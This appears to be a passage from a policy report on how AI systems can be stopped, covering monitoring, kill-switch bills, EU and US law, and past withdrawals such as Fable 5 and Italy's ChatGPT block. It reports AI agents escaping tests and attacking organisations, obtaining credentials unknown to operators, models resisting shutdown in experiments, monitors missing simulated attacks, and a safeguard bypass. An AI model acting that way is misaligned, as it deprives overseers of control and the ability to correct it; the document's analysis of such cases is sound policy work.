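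OpenAI has since introduced an AI monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, Axios reports. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though that is the company's own judgement, made in hindsight. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would save time but could interrupt service for many customers over a false alarm.

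Monitoring misses things, too. Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the company's monitoring had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so the result doesn't show how often the monitoring would miss ordinary misbehaviour.

Tracing the source also comes before choosing a response. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants played senior US security officials advising the president. They found they needed to know who or what was behind the attack to shape an international response. Even when people know the source, they may disagree about how serious the incident is. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of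 Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

Commercial harm is usually easy to trace to a company but can be hard to notice. Security monitors look for signs such as stolen passwords or sabotage. The shopping assistant shows none of these when it presses a customer who is short of money, because the retailer wants it to do that. To detect the harm, somebody outside the sales department would have to monitor measures such as complaints, refunds or debts. Calder-Wang and Kim needed 15 years of data to estimate how pricing software affected rents, so a rule that lets staff pause an agent within 30 minutes would not have helped those tenants.

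### Six properties that make systems hard to stop

The six properties in *Can't we just unplug it?* help explain why the same shutdown method works on one system and not on another. Most of the essay's examples come from outside AI: flash floods for rapidity, treacherous coups for imperceptibility, decentralised insurgencies for robustness, large banks for dependence, armies for defence and computer viruses for expansionism. Rapidity and imperceptibility are closely related because people who notice a danger early have more time to react.

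Enough of any one of the six can make a system very hard to unplug. Expansionism is especially troublesome because a system that spreads often acquires the others too. It gains spare copies, and people may not notice its growth until the growth is too fast to stop.

Competition encourages dependence on AI. It also encourages fast improvement and robustness, because companies want their services to get better quickly and keep running when machines fail. Companies have less reason to want an AI that hides or copies itself, though this could happen by mistake or malice. According to the essay, dependence will probably cause trouble before the other factors do, and letting people regard AI systems as friends or partners carries large risks.

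Some of these obstacles have clearer remedies than others. A society can avoid depending on unproven systems, or plan how to help people when it has to remove one. Better tools for examining how models work could make harmful aims easier to see. Faster shutdown mechanisms for data centres might help a little against rapidity. The essay finds no clear remedy for robustness and no obvious technical one for defence. It relies on analogy rather than measurement, so it can't show how hard any particular system would be to stop. Its list of obstacles is still useful to check before a firm or a hospital adopts a system.

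### Last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide

An AI might spread to computers in many countries before anyone acted. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who thought a local cutoff would probably be trivial to build, is much more pessimistic about this case. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three measures that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice.

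The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. The effect on data centres is uncertain because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding would cut its strength to about a tenth. The pulses might do more damage to power lines, and people would need electricity to fight whatever remained of the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

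Shutting down the internet would stop copies of the AI from spreading and working together, but the internet has few central points where this could be done. Twelve organisations run the main servers of its address system, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. Even if all twelve stopped, computers would keep using stored copies of the addresses, and most lookups would take about a day to fail. Physically cutting the ten to twenty busiest exchanges and the main undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private networks would still carry some. A shutdown would also cut connections that banks, emergency services, traffic control and industrial plants rely on.

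Vermeer also considers using other AI programs that would spread through networks and compete with the rogue AI for resources or hunt it down. This would be more targeted than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but it is speculative, and people might lose control of these programs as well.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable answer, so governments should coordinate beforehand and focus on preventing such a situation. Import AI (2025), Jack Clark's newsletter, concluded more bluntly that for now humanity should expect to lose a fight of this kind. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better wherever people can identify specific targets. A company that sells to the public has known offices and suppliers, so none of the three measures would make sense against its product.

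### Is shutdown as hard as people assume?

Many arguments about off switches assume that a capable AI would try to stay on, and some leading models have resisted shutdown in experiments. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts those results but thinks people conclude too much from them. He disputes the claim that it is difficult to design competent agents that will shut down on request when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

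The theoretical argument for that claim is that an agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, so agents with very different goals would all have a reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, and one of them might be respect for what people want. Whether it resists then depends on how it weighs these goals, which the argument does not establish. A catastrophe would also defeat many goals that an agent might have, so the agent would have less reason to resist in the cases that matter most.

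Thorstad also considers a formal version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who shows that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent a shutdown whenever it prefers what would happen if it stayed on. Thorstad responds with the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. All else equal, the dog would rather eat it, but that preference changes when Thorstad tells it to drop it. An agent could likewise prefer to finish its work unless someone asks it to stop.

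Experiments on whether AI models resist shutdown have had mixed results. Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models in what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive study so far. The three most capable models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Stronger wording reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. In a separate test, a Google DeepMind team eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down.

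Thorstad objects that this is one study of one task in which the models did no harm, and that most of the remaining trouble came from a single model. These are fair objections to a confident prediction of catastrophe, but they are weaker as reassurance because newer models have since been released and an AI that usually complies may still fail to when it matters. Thorstad also warns that designing models to accept shutdown can make them perform worse, which gives companies a commercial reason not to design them that way.

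His critique concerns what an agent does when somebody asks it to stop. It does not address most of the ladder's other problems. Even an obedient licensed copy will keep running if nobody with access asks it to stop, and a hospital without a substitute will still object to losing its system. The evidence for these problems varies. Data centres have kept running after losing the grid, and Colgan and colleagues report that agents have obtained credentials unknown to their operators. But Colgan and colleagues made up the case in which several rungs fail together.

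### The kill switch as a target

A switch built to stop a dangerous AI could also let the wrong person shut down a useful one. In the Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a group of lawyers and technologists opposes the AI Kill Switch Act. They argue that mandatory switches would not solve the problem that worries the switches' supporters and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They would prefer rigorous testing and systems that are secure and resilient from the start.

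Vermeer describes a parallel problem on the internet, where a defence against small attacks created an opportunity for a large one. Engineers designed a more secure way of directing traffic, in which networks check each other's messages against cryptographic certificates. The certificates depend on a few central organisations. Anyone who stole their keys or forced them to cooperate could forge messages to divert traffic or make whole networks unreachable.

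The same could happen with AI. Someone who stole the password for a switch that halts one agent could do little with it, but someone who stole the password for a whole model service could cut off every bank and hospital that uses the model. A criminal might threaten to do this unless paid, and a hostile government might do it during a crisis. The danger increases with the number of services that one switch controls and the number of people who can operate it.

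Better design can reduce this risk but not remove it. A company could let one person halt a single agent but require two to approve a broad shutdown, although the extra approval would slow a shutdown in an emergency. It could also keep the switch on a system separate from the AI, so that an attacker who got into one would not control both. The objection is therefore much stronger against a single switch with enormous reach than against the narrow controls that companies already need to run their services.

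### Stopping a commercial product

If the retailer hosts the assistant through an ordinary model service and agrees to stop it, very little can go wrong technically. The retailer removes the assistant from its website, cancels its credentials and checks that no requests are still reaching the model. Feldgoise and colleagues include verification among the steps of any shutdown, and this is simple here because the developer can see whether requests have stopped. The retailer still has to deal with orders the assistant has already placed.

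Suppose, though, that the retailer has sold the assistant to 200 other shops, which run it on their own computers. Each shop would then have to shut down its own copy, and some may have adapted it or passed it on. The retailer can stop supplying updates and ask for the copies back, but it can't confirm that everyone has deleted them. If the model's weights are public, a shop could also use them to build a similar assistant.

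Integration also makes a shutdown harder. The assistant may have taken over refunds, stock control and fraud checks since the retailer installed it, so turning it off would leave customers without refunds even if the retailer only wanted to end the sales pitch. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping people who know how to do the work, an independent fallback and a tested way of switching to it. A retailer that can separate the sales function from the rest could turn that part off first, without using the fallback. If it waits until nobody remembers how to handle refunds without the assistant, it may have the authority to turn the assistant off but be unable to do so without stopping refunds.

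Refusal is harder to overcome than either, because the retailer is best placed to stop the assistant. If the retailer won't act, the developer can cut it off, but that also stops whatever else the retailer does with the model. If the retailer runs its own copy, the cloud company or data centre has to act instead, and may stop other customers' services by mistake. These companies also earn money from the retailer and may worry about breaking their contracts. The retailer needs customers to find it, so it can't hide as an escaped agent might. But its lawyers can contest an order to stop, and the assistant may keep selling until a court decides.

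## Who can legally order a shutdown

If the retailer refuses to turn off its shopping assistant, someone needs legal authority to overrule it. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that no US official has a general power to stop AI systems, because Congress has not created one. Congress and California have both considered emergency powers, but these target catastrophes and loss of control, so a system that makes money as its owner planned would rarely trigger them. Older laws on consumer protection, competition and privacy fit such a system better. They work slowly, but courts and regulators have already used them to stop or restrict AI products. The EU's AI Act falls between the proposed emergency powers and these older laws.

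### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act*, introduced on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917 (U.S. Congress, 2026). Lieu's draft of 13 July, which may differ from the introduced text, covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The company must also offer the system to others and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The retailer would almost certainly fall below this threshold, but the developer of the model it rents might not.

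Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or uses, and shut the model down. In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate. When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

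The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The draft lists four kinds.

| Covered incident | A profitable system that works as its owner wants |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | Counts only if somebody has already given such an instruction |
| Conduct that a developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Usually falls outside, because the owner intended the conduct |
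| Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from monitoring or shutdown controls | Falls outside if the system hides nothing from those controls |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | Falls outside, because profit is the intended goal |

The word "intend" excludes a lot of harm, including the harm from RealPage's rent software. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination among landlords causes about $1.26 billion in damage a year, more than twelve times the bill's threshold. But landlords use such software to earn more from their buildings, and it did what they wanted. The bill would probably also exclude RealPage because of its development cost, since ordinary pricing software takes far less than $100 million of computing power to develop.

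The wording leaves some room for argument, because the draft refers to conduct unintended by "a developer or operator", and in the retailer's case these are different companies. A government lawyer could argue that the conduct was unintended because the developer never meant its model to press people who are short of money, even though the retailer did. The damage would still have to reach $100 million. The first row of the table is also open to argument, because the draft does not specify that the system itself must do the sabotage. A company might therefore cause a covered incident by obstructing a court's shutdown order.

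Making the power depend on intention also gives companies that want to avoid a shutdown a reason to claim they meant their system to behave as it did. Few would make that claim lightly, because it would hurt them in a consumer lawsuit. Still, an owner who harms customers deliberately would be safer from this particular power than one who harms them by accident.

The bill also does not fully fit the events that prompted it. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents it as an answer to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and the government's use of an export law to restrict Anthropic's newest models. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, and the draft excludes structured testing. Supporters could reply that the attack was no longer part of the test because the agents had left the controlled environment. The Anthropic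 case is harder to fit because the draft does not count a dangerous capability on its own as a covered incident. According to Perez, the government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding.

A company would have to obey an order while challenging it. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, the Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. Meanwhile it would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records and warn users how the order might affect them. The Secretary would check compliance and report to Congress. The draft sets no date or condition for ending an order.

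Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so defiance would ruin it. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year takes in over $20 million a day and could in theory pay the penalty and keep defying the order. The Secretary could then refer the case to the Attorney General, who could take the company to court.

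Neither this bill nor S. 5417, a related Senate bill, has become law. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, published on 23 November 2026, counted three proposals for such powers from California and Congress, none of them enacted. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

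### California's emergency power

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. He later asked for a kill switch himself. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill at least 50 people, involve chemical or biological weapons, or cause losses above $1 billion through theft or damage, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

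Newsom changed his mind after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, including a way to require a kill switch. The order did not itself require companies to install one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

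The resulting recommendations would let state officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing, and let officials cap AI development in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

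To issue that order, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate what had happened. An order would take effect at once and stay in force during an appeal, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it temporarily.

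Under the plan, the developer would have the first duty to contain a fault. The state would step in only if the danger were grave and the developer could not or would not act, according to an Arabic-language report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Developers would prepare containment plans with their cloud companies, and independent specialists would regularly test those plans. The drafters concede that models already running on outside servers would be hard to stop.

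California's plan covers companies that refuse to act, but refusal alone would not trigger an order. The shopping assistant leaves customers with debts, which would not count as an imminent catastrophe. Even a loss above $1 billion might not qualify if it came from adding $25 a month to the rent of millions of flats, because there would be no single moment of danger.

The recommendations are not binding, and as of December 2026 California has no such power. CalMatters reports that legislators could propose bills once they returned on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January, has said he intends to work with them to turn the recommendations into law. Any such law could face a federal challenge. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to fight state AI laws in court.

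### European product rules

The EU's AI Act comes closest to describing the shopping assistant. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability, including one that arises from a "specific social or economic situation", if this distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if nobody intended the distortion. An assistant that detects when customers are short of money and pushes them to spend may well break the ban.

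The retailer would probably argue that it was only advertising. The Act's preamble supports this defence up to a point, since it states that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A regulator would also have to prove significant harm, which could be difficult if each customer overspent by $50. A pattern of people taking on debts they could not repay would make a much stronger case.

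Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, national authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that breaks the Act's rules and endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The company gets at most 15 working days to comply. The power works much like a product recall, and the same authorities already police ordinary products such as toys and machinery. They can use it without a catastrophe and regardless of what the owner intended. It would be hard to use against a system that only overcharges people, because a high price does not usually endanger safety or fundamental rights.

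The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, the kind that developers rent out for many uses. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may discuss the problem with the developer and accept binding commitments instead.

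The Commission can act when a developer breaks its duties under the Act or when an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk more broadly than the American proposals define catastrophe. Its definition includes large effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread through the many products built on a model. Manipulation of customers could qualify if it reached that scale, but manipulation by one retailer's assistant almost certainly would not.

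The Act also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The EU has postponed this duty until at least December 2027. High-risk systems include those that assess whether people can get credit, so the bank from earlier would need staff who could stop its lending model. The rejected applicant could not press the button, and the bank might see no reason to do so if the model was turning away customers who would have earned it little.

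### Ordinary law

Most of the laws that already apply to commercial AI are older than the systems. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices, and its test for unfairness fits the shopping assistant far better than anything in the kill switch bill. The FTC must show that a practice causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. The owner's profit does not count as such a benefit, and the FTC does not have to prove that the owner intended harm.

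The remedy can be a restriction that lasts years. In December 2023 the FTC reached a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and staff had followed or accused them. Rite Aid's shops stayed open, and other companies could still use facial recognition.

The FTC can also make a company destroy a model. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. It had accused the company of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping photos after users closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had built with them. Deletion goes further than a shutdown because the company cannot switch the system back on. It also removes any benefit the company might keep from the data. But such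 an order covers only copies that the company controls, so it would do little about an open-weight model.

Competition law can restrict a system that raises prices, as it did in the RealPage settlement. It applies only when competition is harmed, so a system that exploits customers without weakening its rivals may escape. Privacy law can take a whole service offline. Italy's data protection authority did not have to show that ChatGPT had cost anyone money when, in March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting such data to train ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it in late April after making changes.

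Regulators can move fastest where a company needs a licence. On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended, with immediate effect, the permits that let Cruise run its robotaxis without a human driver. A Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle knocked her into its path. The department said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise had to satisfy the department before it could get the permits back. An online shopping assistant needs no licence, so no regulator can stop it by suspending one.

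Some governments bypass the owner and block access inside their own borders. Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. People had been using Grok to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. A national block is useful when the owner is abroad, because the government can order local network companies to block the service instead. But it stops every use of the service in that country, and Grok kept running elsewhere.

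Ordinary law is usually slow because somebody has to investigate and prove a case. A judge can shorten the wait with a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case ends. In the United States, judges deciding whether to grant one generally consider how likely the challenger is to win, whether waiting would cause damage that money could not repair, what each side would lose, and what the public interest requires. They therefore have to consider users who depend on the system, which may favour an order that stops the assistant's sales pitch but keeps its refund service running.

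### What the stopping rules leave out

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. He mentions a Korean law that provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. None of the forty instruments fully specified how the people involved should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve or when the system may run again.

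The survey covers rules on AI governance, so it provides little evidence of how often consumer or competition law could be used to order a shutdown. The count also doesn't show that thirty-three governments have no way to stop an AI, since one country can have several instruments and a general law may fill the gap. It is better evidence that lawmakers have thought much harder about starting AI systems than about stopping them. In Perez's separate study of AI incidents, when economic harm occurred and a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional.

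The rules for restarting a system deserve more attention than they get. If an order has no end date, a company that has repaired its system may have to keep it off while officials decide what counts as safe. But a company could also make a small change, restart the service and keep profiting from the same harm if the order ends too easily. California's recommendations cover this more fully than H.R. 9917 because they would require officials to lift an order when the imminent danger passed. That condition suits a sudden emergency. For the shopping assistant, a judge might instead require the retailer to show that it no longer uses signs of financial distress.

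Perez proposes that companies maintain a working way to stop an AI agent at every point where someone could halt it. Under this proposal, a public authority could issue emergency orders to infrastructure companies, and regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to see the evidence. Access to evidence may matter most for commercial harm, because the company usually holds the records of what its system did to customers.

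### Who should decide

H.R. 9917 names who would order a shutdown, which answers part of Klaassen and Frazier's complaint about such proposals. It is less precise about when an order is justified and how much it may shut off. An order can be triggered by a system that disobeys its operator in "another high-stakes context" or conceals an "intention", but the draft explains neither term. The Secretary could order anything from suspending one account to shutting down a model that thousands of businesses rent.

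A vague trigger is more worrying when a politician holds the power to order a shutdown. The Secretary of Homeland Security serves at the president's pleasure, and a president could use a shutdown to punish a company or silence a chatbot that criticises the government. Relations between the Trump administration and Anthropic show how people can come to suspect such motives. *Trump AI Policy Analysis 2026* (Tokmakov, 2026) reports that Anthropic sued the administration in two courts on 9 March 2026 over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it as a supply-chain risk. Three months later the government used an export-control directive to restrict Anthropic's newest models.

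This sequence does not prove retaliation, and the government may have had sound security reasons. Outsiders cannot easily check its reasons because it did not publish the directive or explain its legal basis. The law firm Spencer Fane reports that on 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration what standards and legal authorities it would use to restrict AI models. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe systems, provided it used a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

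Leaving the decision to the company avoids political abuse and lets people who know the system act within minutes. This may be the best arrangement for an escaped agent, because the company usually wants to regain control of it. It fails when the company makes money from the harm its product causes.

An independent commission could have the expertise without taking orders from a company or a president. A proposed ballot initiative in California, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would create one. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, the commission could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, investigate companies and delay some increases in what their AI systems can do. The initiative's list of dangers goes beyond AI escaping human control to include a "dangerous concentration of economic, informational, or political power",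 but the commission could issue emergency orders only when catastrophic harm was imminent.

A formally independent commission may not remain independent, because it needs evidence about the systems it oversees and may get that evidence from auditors whom the companies pay. Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs so that the labs will keep working with them. California's experts suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them. They also recommended that the state be able to revoke the licence of an auditor that loses its independence.

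Judges are better protected from political pressure than a cabinet member, and they have to hear the company's side. But an AI agent could do great damage while lawyers argue. In such a case, an official should probably be able to act first, with a judge reviewing the order within days and the order expiring unless the judge renews it. H.R. 9917 allows court review, but an order would stay in force until someone lifted it. A company with a strong case might still wait five days for the Secretary's first answer while banks and hospitals went without the model.

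A judge should hear the case before a shutdown, because commercial harm is rarely too urgent to wait for a hearing. If a pricing program has overcharged tenants for years, a few more weeks usually matter less than getting the decision right. The exception is a product that causes serious harm every day, such as a chatbot that pushes vulnerable people into ruinous loans. Even then, a preliminary injunction against the harmful feature would normally be enough.

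People who have the power to shut something down may not use it. Perez gives the example of a man who fell on an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026 and became trapped by his clothing. Anyone present could have pressed the stop button, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit worker did so, and he died ten days later. An official who can shut down an AI may hesitate for less innocent reasons, such as the owner being a political ally or a government supplier.

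Spreading the power among several people makes neglect less likely, but it also leads to more lawsuits and possibly conflicting orders. Tenants sued RealPage in 2022, almost two years before the Justice Department did. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, without waiting for Congress or for the state's new emergency power.

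## What past shutdowns cost and how users reacted

An official who can shut down a popular AI system still has to consider the cost and how users would react. Past withdrawals offer some evidence. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline, and in 2023 Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there for four weeks. OpenAI chose to retire GPT-4o, a model that some users loved. Nepal's 2025 ban on social media did not involve AI, but the government that imposed it fell within a week. None of these withdrawals happened because an owner was making money at other people's expense, so they are better evidence of how people react to losing a system than of how they would judge that reason for shutting one down.

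### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the company received a government order to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Perez cites an Axios report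 whose headline says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

The order relied on export controls. The law firm Steptoe explains that under these rules, giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

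The government acted on a security concern from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials, according to Axios, whose report Steptoe repeats.

Anthropic thought the response was out of proportion. It later tested the same tasks on other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the results. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company also warned that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. These were Anthropic's tests of its own product, but researchers at the government's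 Center for AI Standards and Innovation later agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Outside opinion was divided. A group of security leaders led by Alex Stamos argued in an open letter that the order "has taken the best models away from defenders". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the deemed-export rule "just absurd" in this setting. But the Democratic senator Mark Kelly said he agreed with the Republican administration because he found the models' reach into federal and financial systems very concerning.

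The losses from a shutdown are hard to quantify, and the number of users affected is a poor measure of how much they lose. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but those people had had it for only three days. Very few could have come to depend on it, and most could go back to Opus 4.8.

Businesses that had connected their software to Fable 5 had more work to do. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, notes that the risk was greatest where a company's tools automatically adopted the latest model, because the company might not know which tools were using Fable 5. It had to find them, switch them to another model and check that the replacement complied with its contracts and any industry rules. Steptoe concluded that nothing critical should depend on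 a single model.

VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, a Vietnamese report that draws partly on Reddit posts, describes customers who had upgraded their subscriptions to try the model and wanted their money back after the cut-off. Anthropic offered partial refunds to those who had bought or upgraded between 9 and 14 June. Customers in the EU reported more success in getting refunds than Americans did, because EU law lets people cancel a digital service within 14 days without giving a reason. The government had ordered the cut-off, but these customers complained to Anthropic.

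On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

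After Fable 5 returned, its new classifier blocked more harmless requests during routine programming, and the model passed these to the weaker Opus 4.8. Within days, users complained about restricted coding and censored answers to basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. They also disliked Anthropic's plan to charge extra for the model after a short period, and the company extended that period by five days. The article says the shutdown was the first time a government had caused general access to a model to be suspended. That is true only of worldwide access, because Italy had cut off ChatGPT within its borders three years earlier.

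### Italy's block on ChatGPT, spring 2023

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI discovered a fault that had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority issued its order, and on 31 March OpenAI blocked access from internet addresses in Italy. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found no press report that a ban was coming.

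Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, said publicly that he hoped ChatGPT would return quickly because young people, companies and start-ups were using it for work. Software developers complained online that they had lost part of their daily routine. In its press release *ChatGPT*, the regulator, Garante privacy, gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet its requirements and said it would then suspend the restriction. OpenAI introduced age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and the service returned on 28 April. The regulator's investigation continued, and in November 2024 it decided to fine OpenAI €15 million, according to Chiara (2025).

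The block came suddenly and applied to one country, which made it a natural experiment. Economists could compare Italians with similar people who still had ChatGPT, using a method called difference-in-differences. It measures how much Italians changed when the block began and removes whatever change occurred elsewhere at the same time. For output, the estimate can be written as a ratio:

effect = (Italy during ÷ Italy before) ÷ (elsewhere during ÷ elsewhere before)

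A result of 1 means the block made no difference, and 0.9 means it reduced output by 10%. The method works only if Italians would have followed the same trend as everyone else without the block.

#### Programmers' output

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used this method to study 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal who were active on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They followed the developers for eight weeks before the block, the four weeks it lasted and four weeks afterwards. They measured output by counting new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to add code to a project. They also matched Italians with foreign developers who had similar profiles and habits.

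Average output among Italian developers fell 6.4% during the ChatGPT block. Beginners, defined as the quarter of developers with the newest accounts, produced 15.2% less, while more experienced developers showed no significant change. Average output recovered after ChatGPT returned, but beginners' output had not fully recovered four weeks later. Italian developers also took up new programming languages 8.4% less often during the block, although that result is statistically weaker.

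Output was about 8% lower in the first week of the block and 7% lower in the fourth, but the differences in the second and third weeks were too small to distinguish from chance. It does not appear that people steadily got used to being without ChatGPT, and the weekly variation makes the average less certain than it appears on its own.

An earlier study of the same block reached a different conclusion about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the block and four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced users became about two percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from a base of 23%, and other programmers accepted more of their proposed code. Experienced users resolved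 fewer reported problems.

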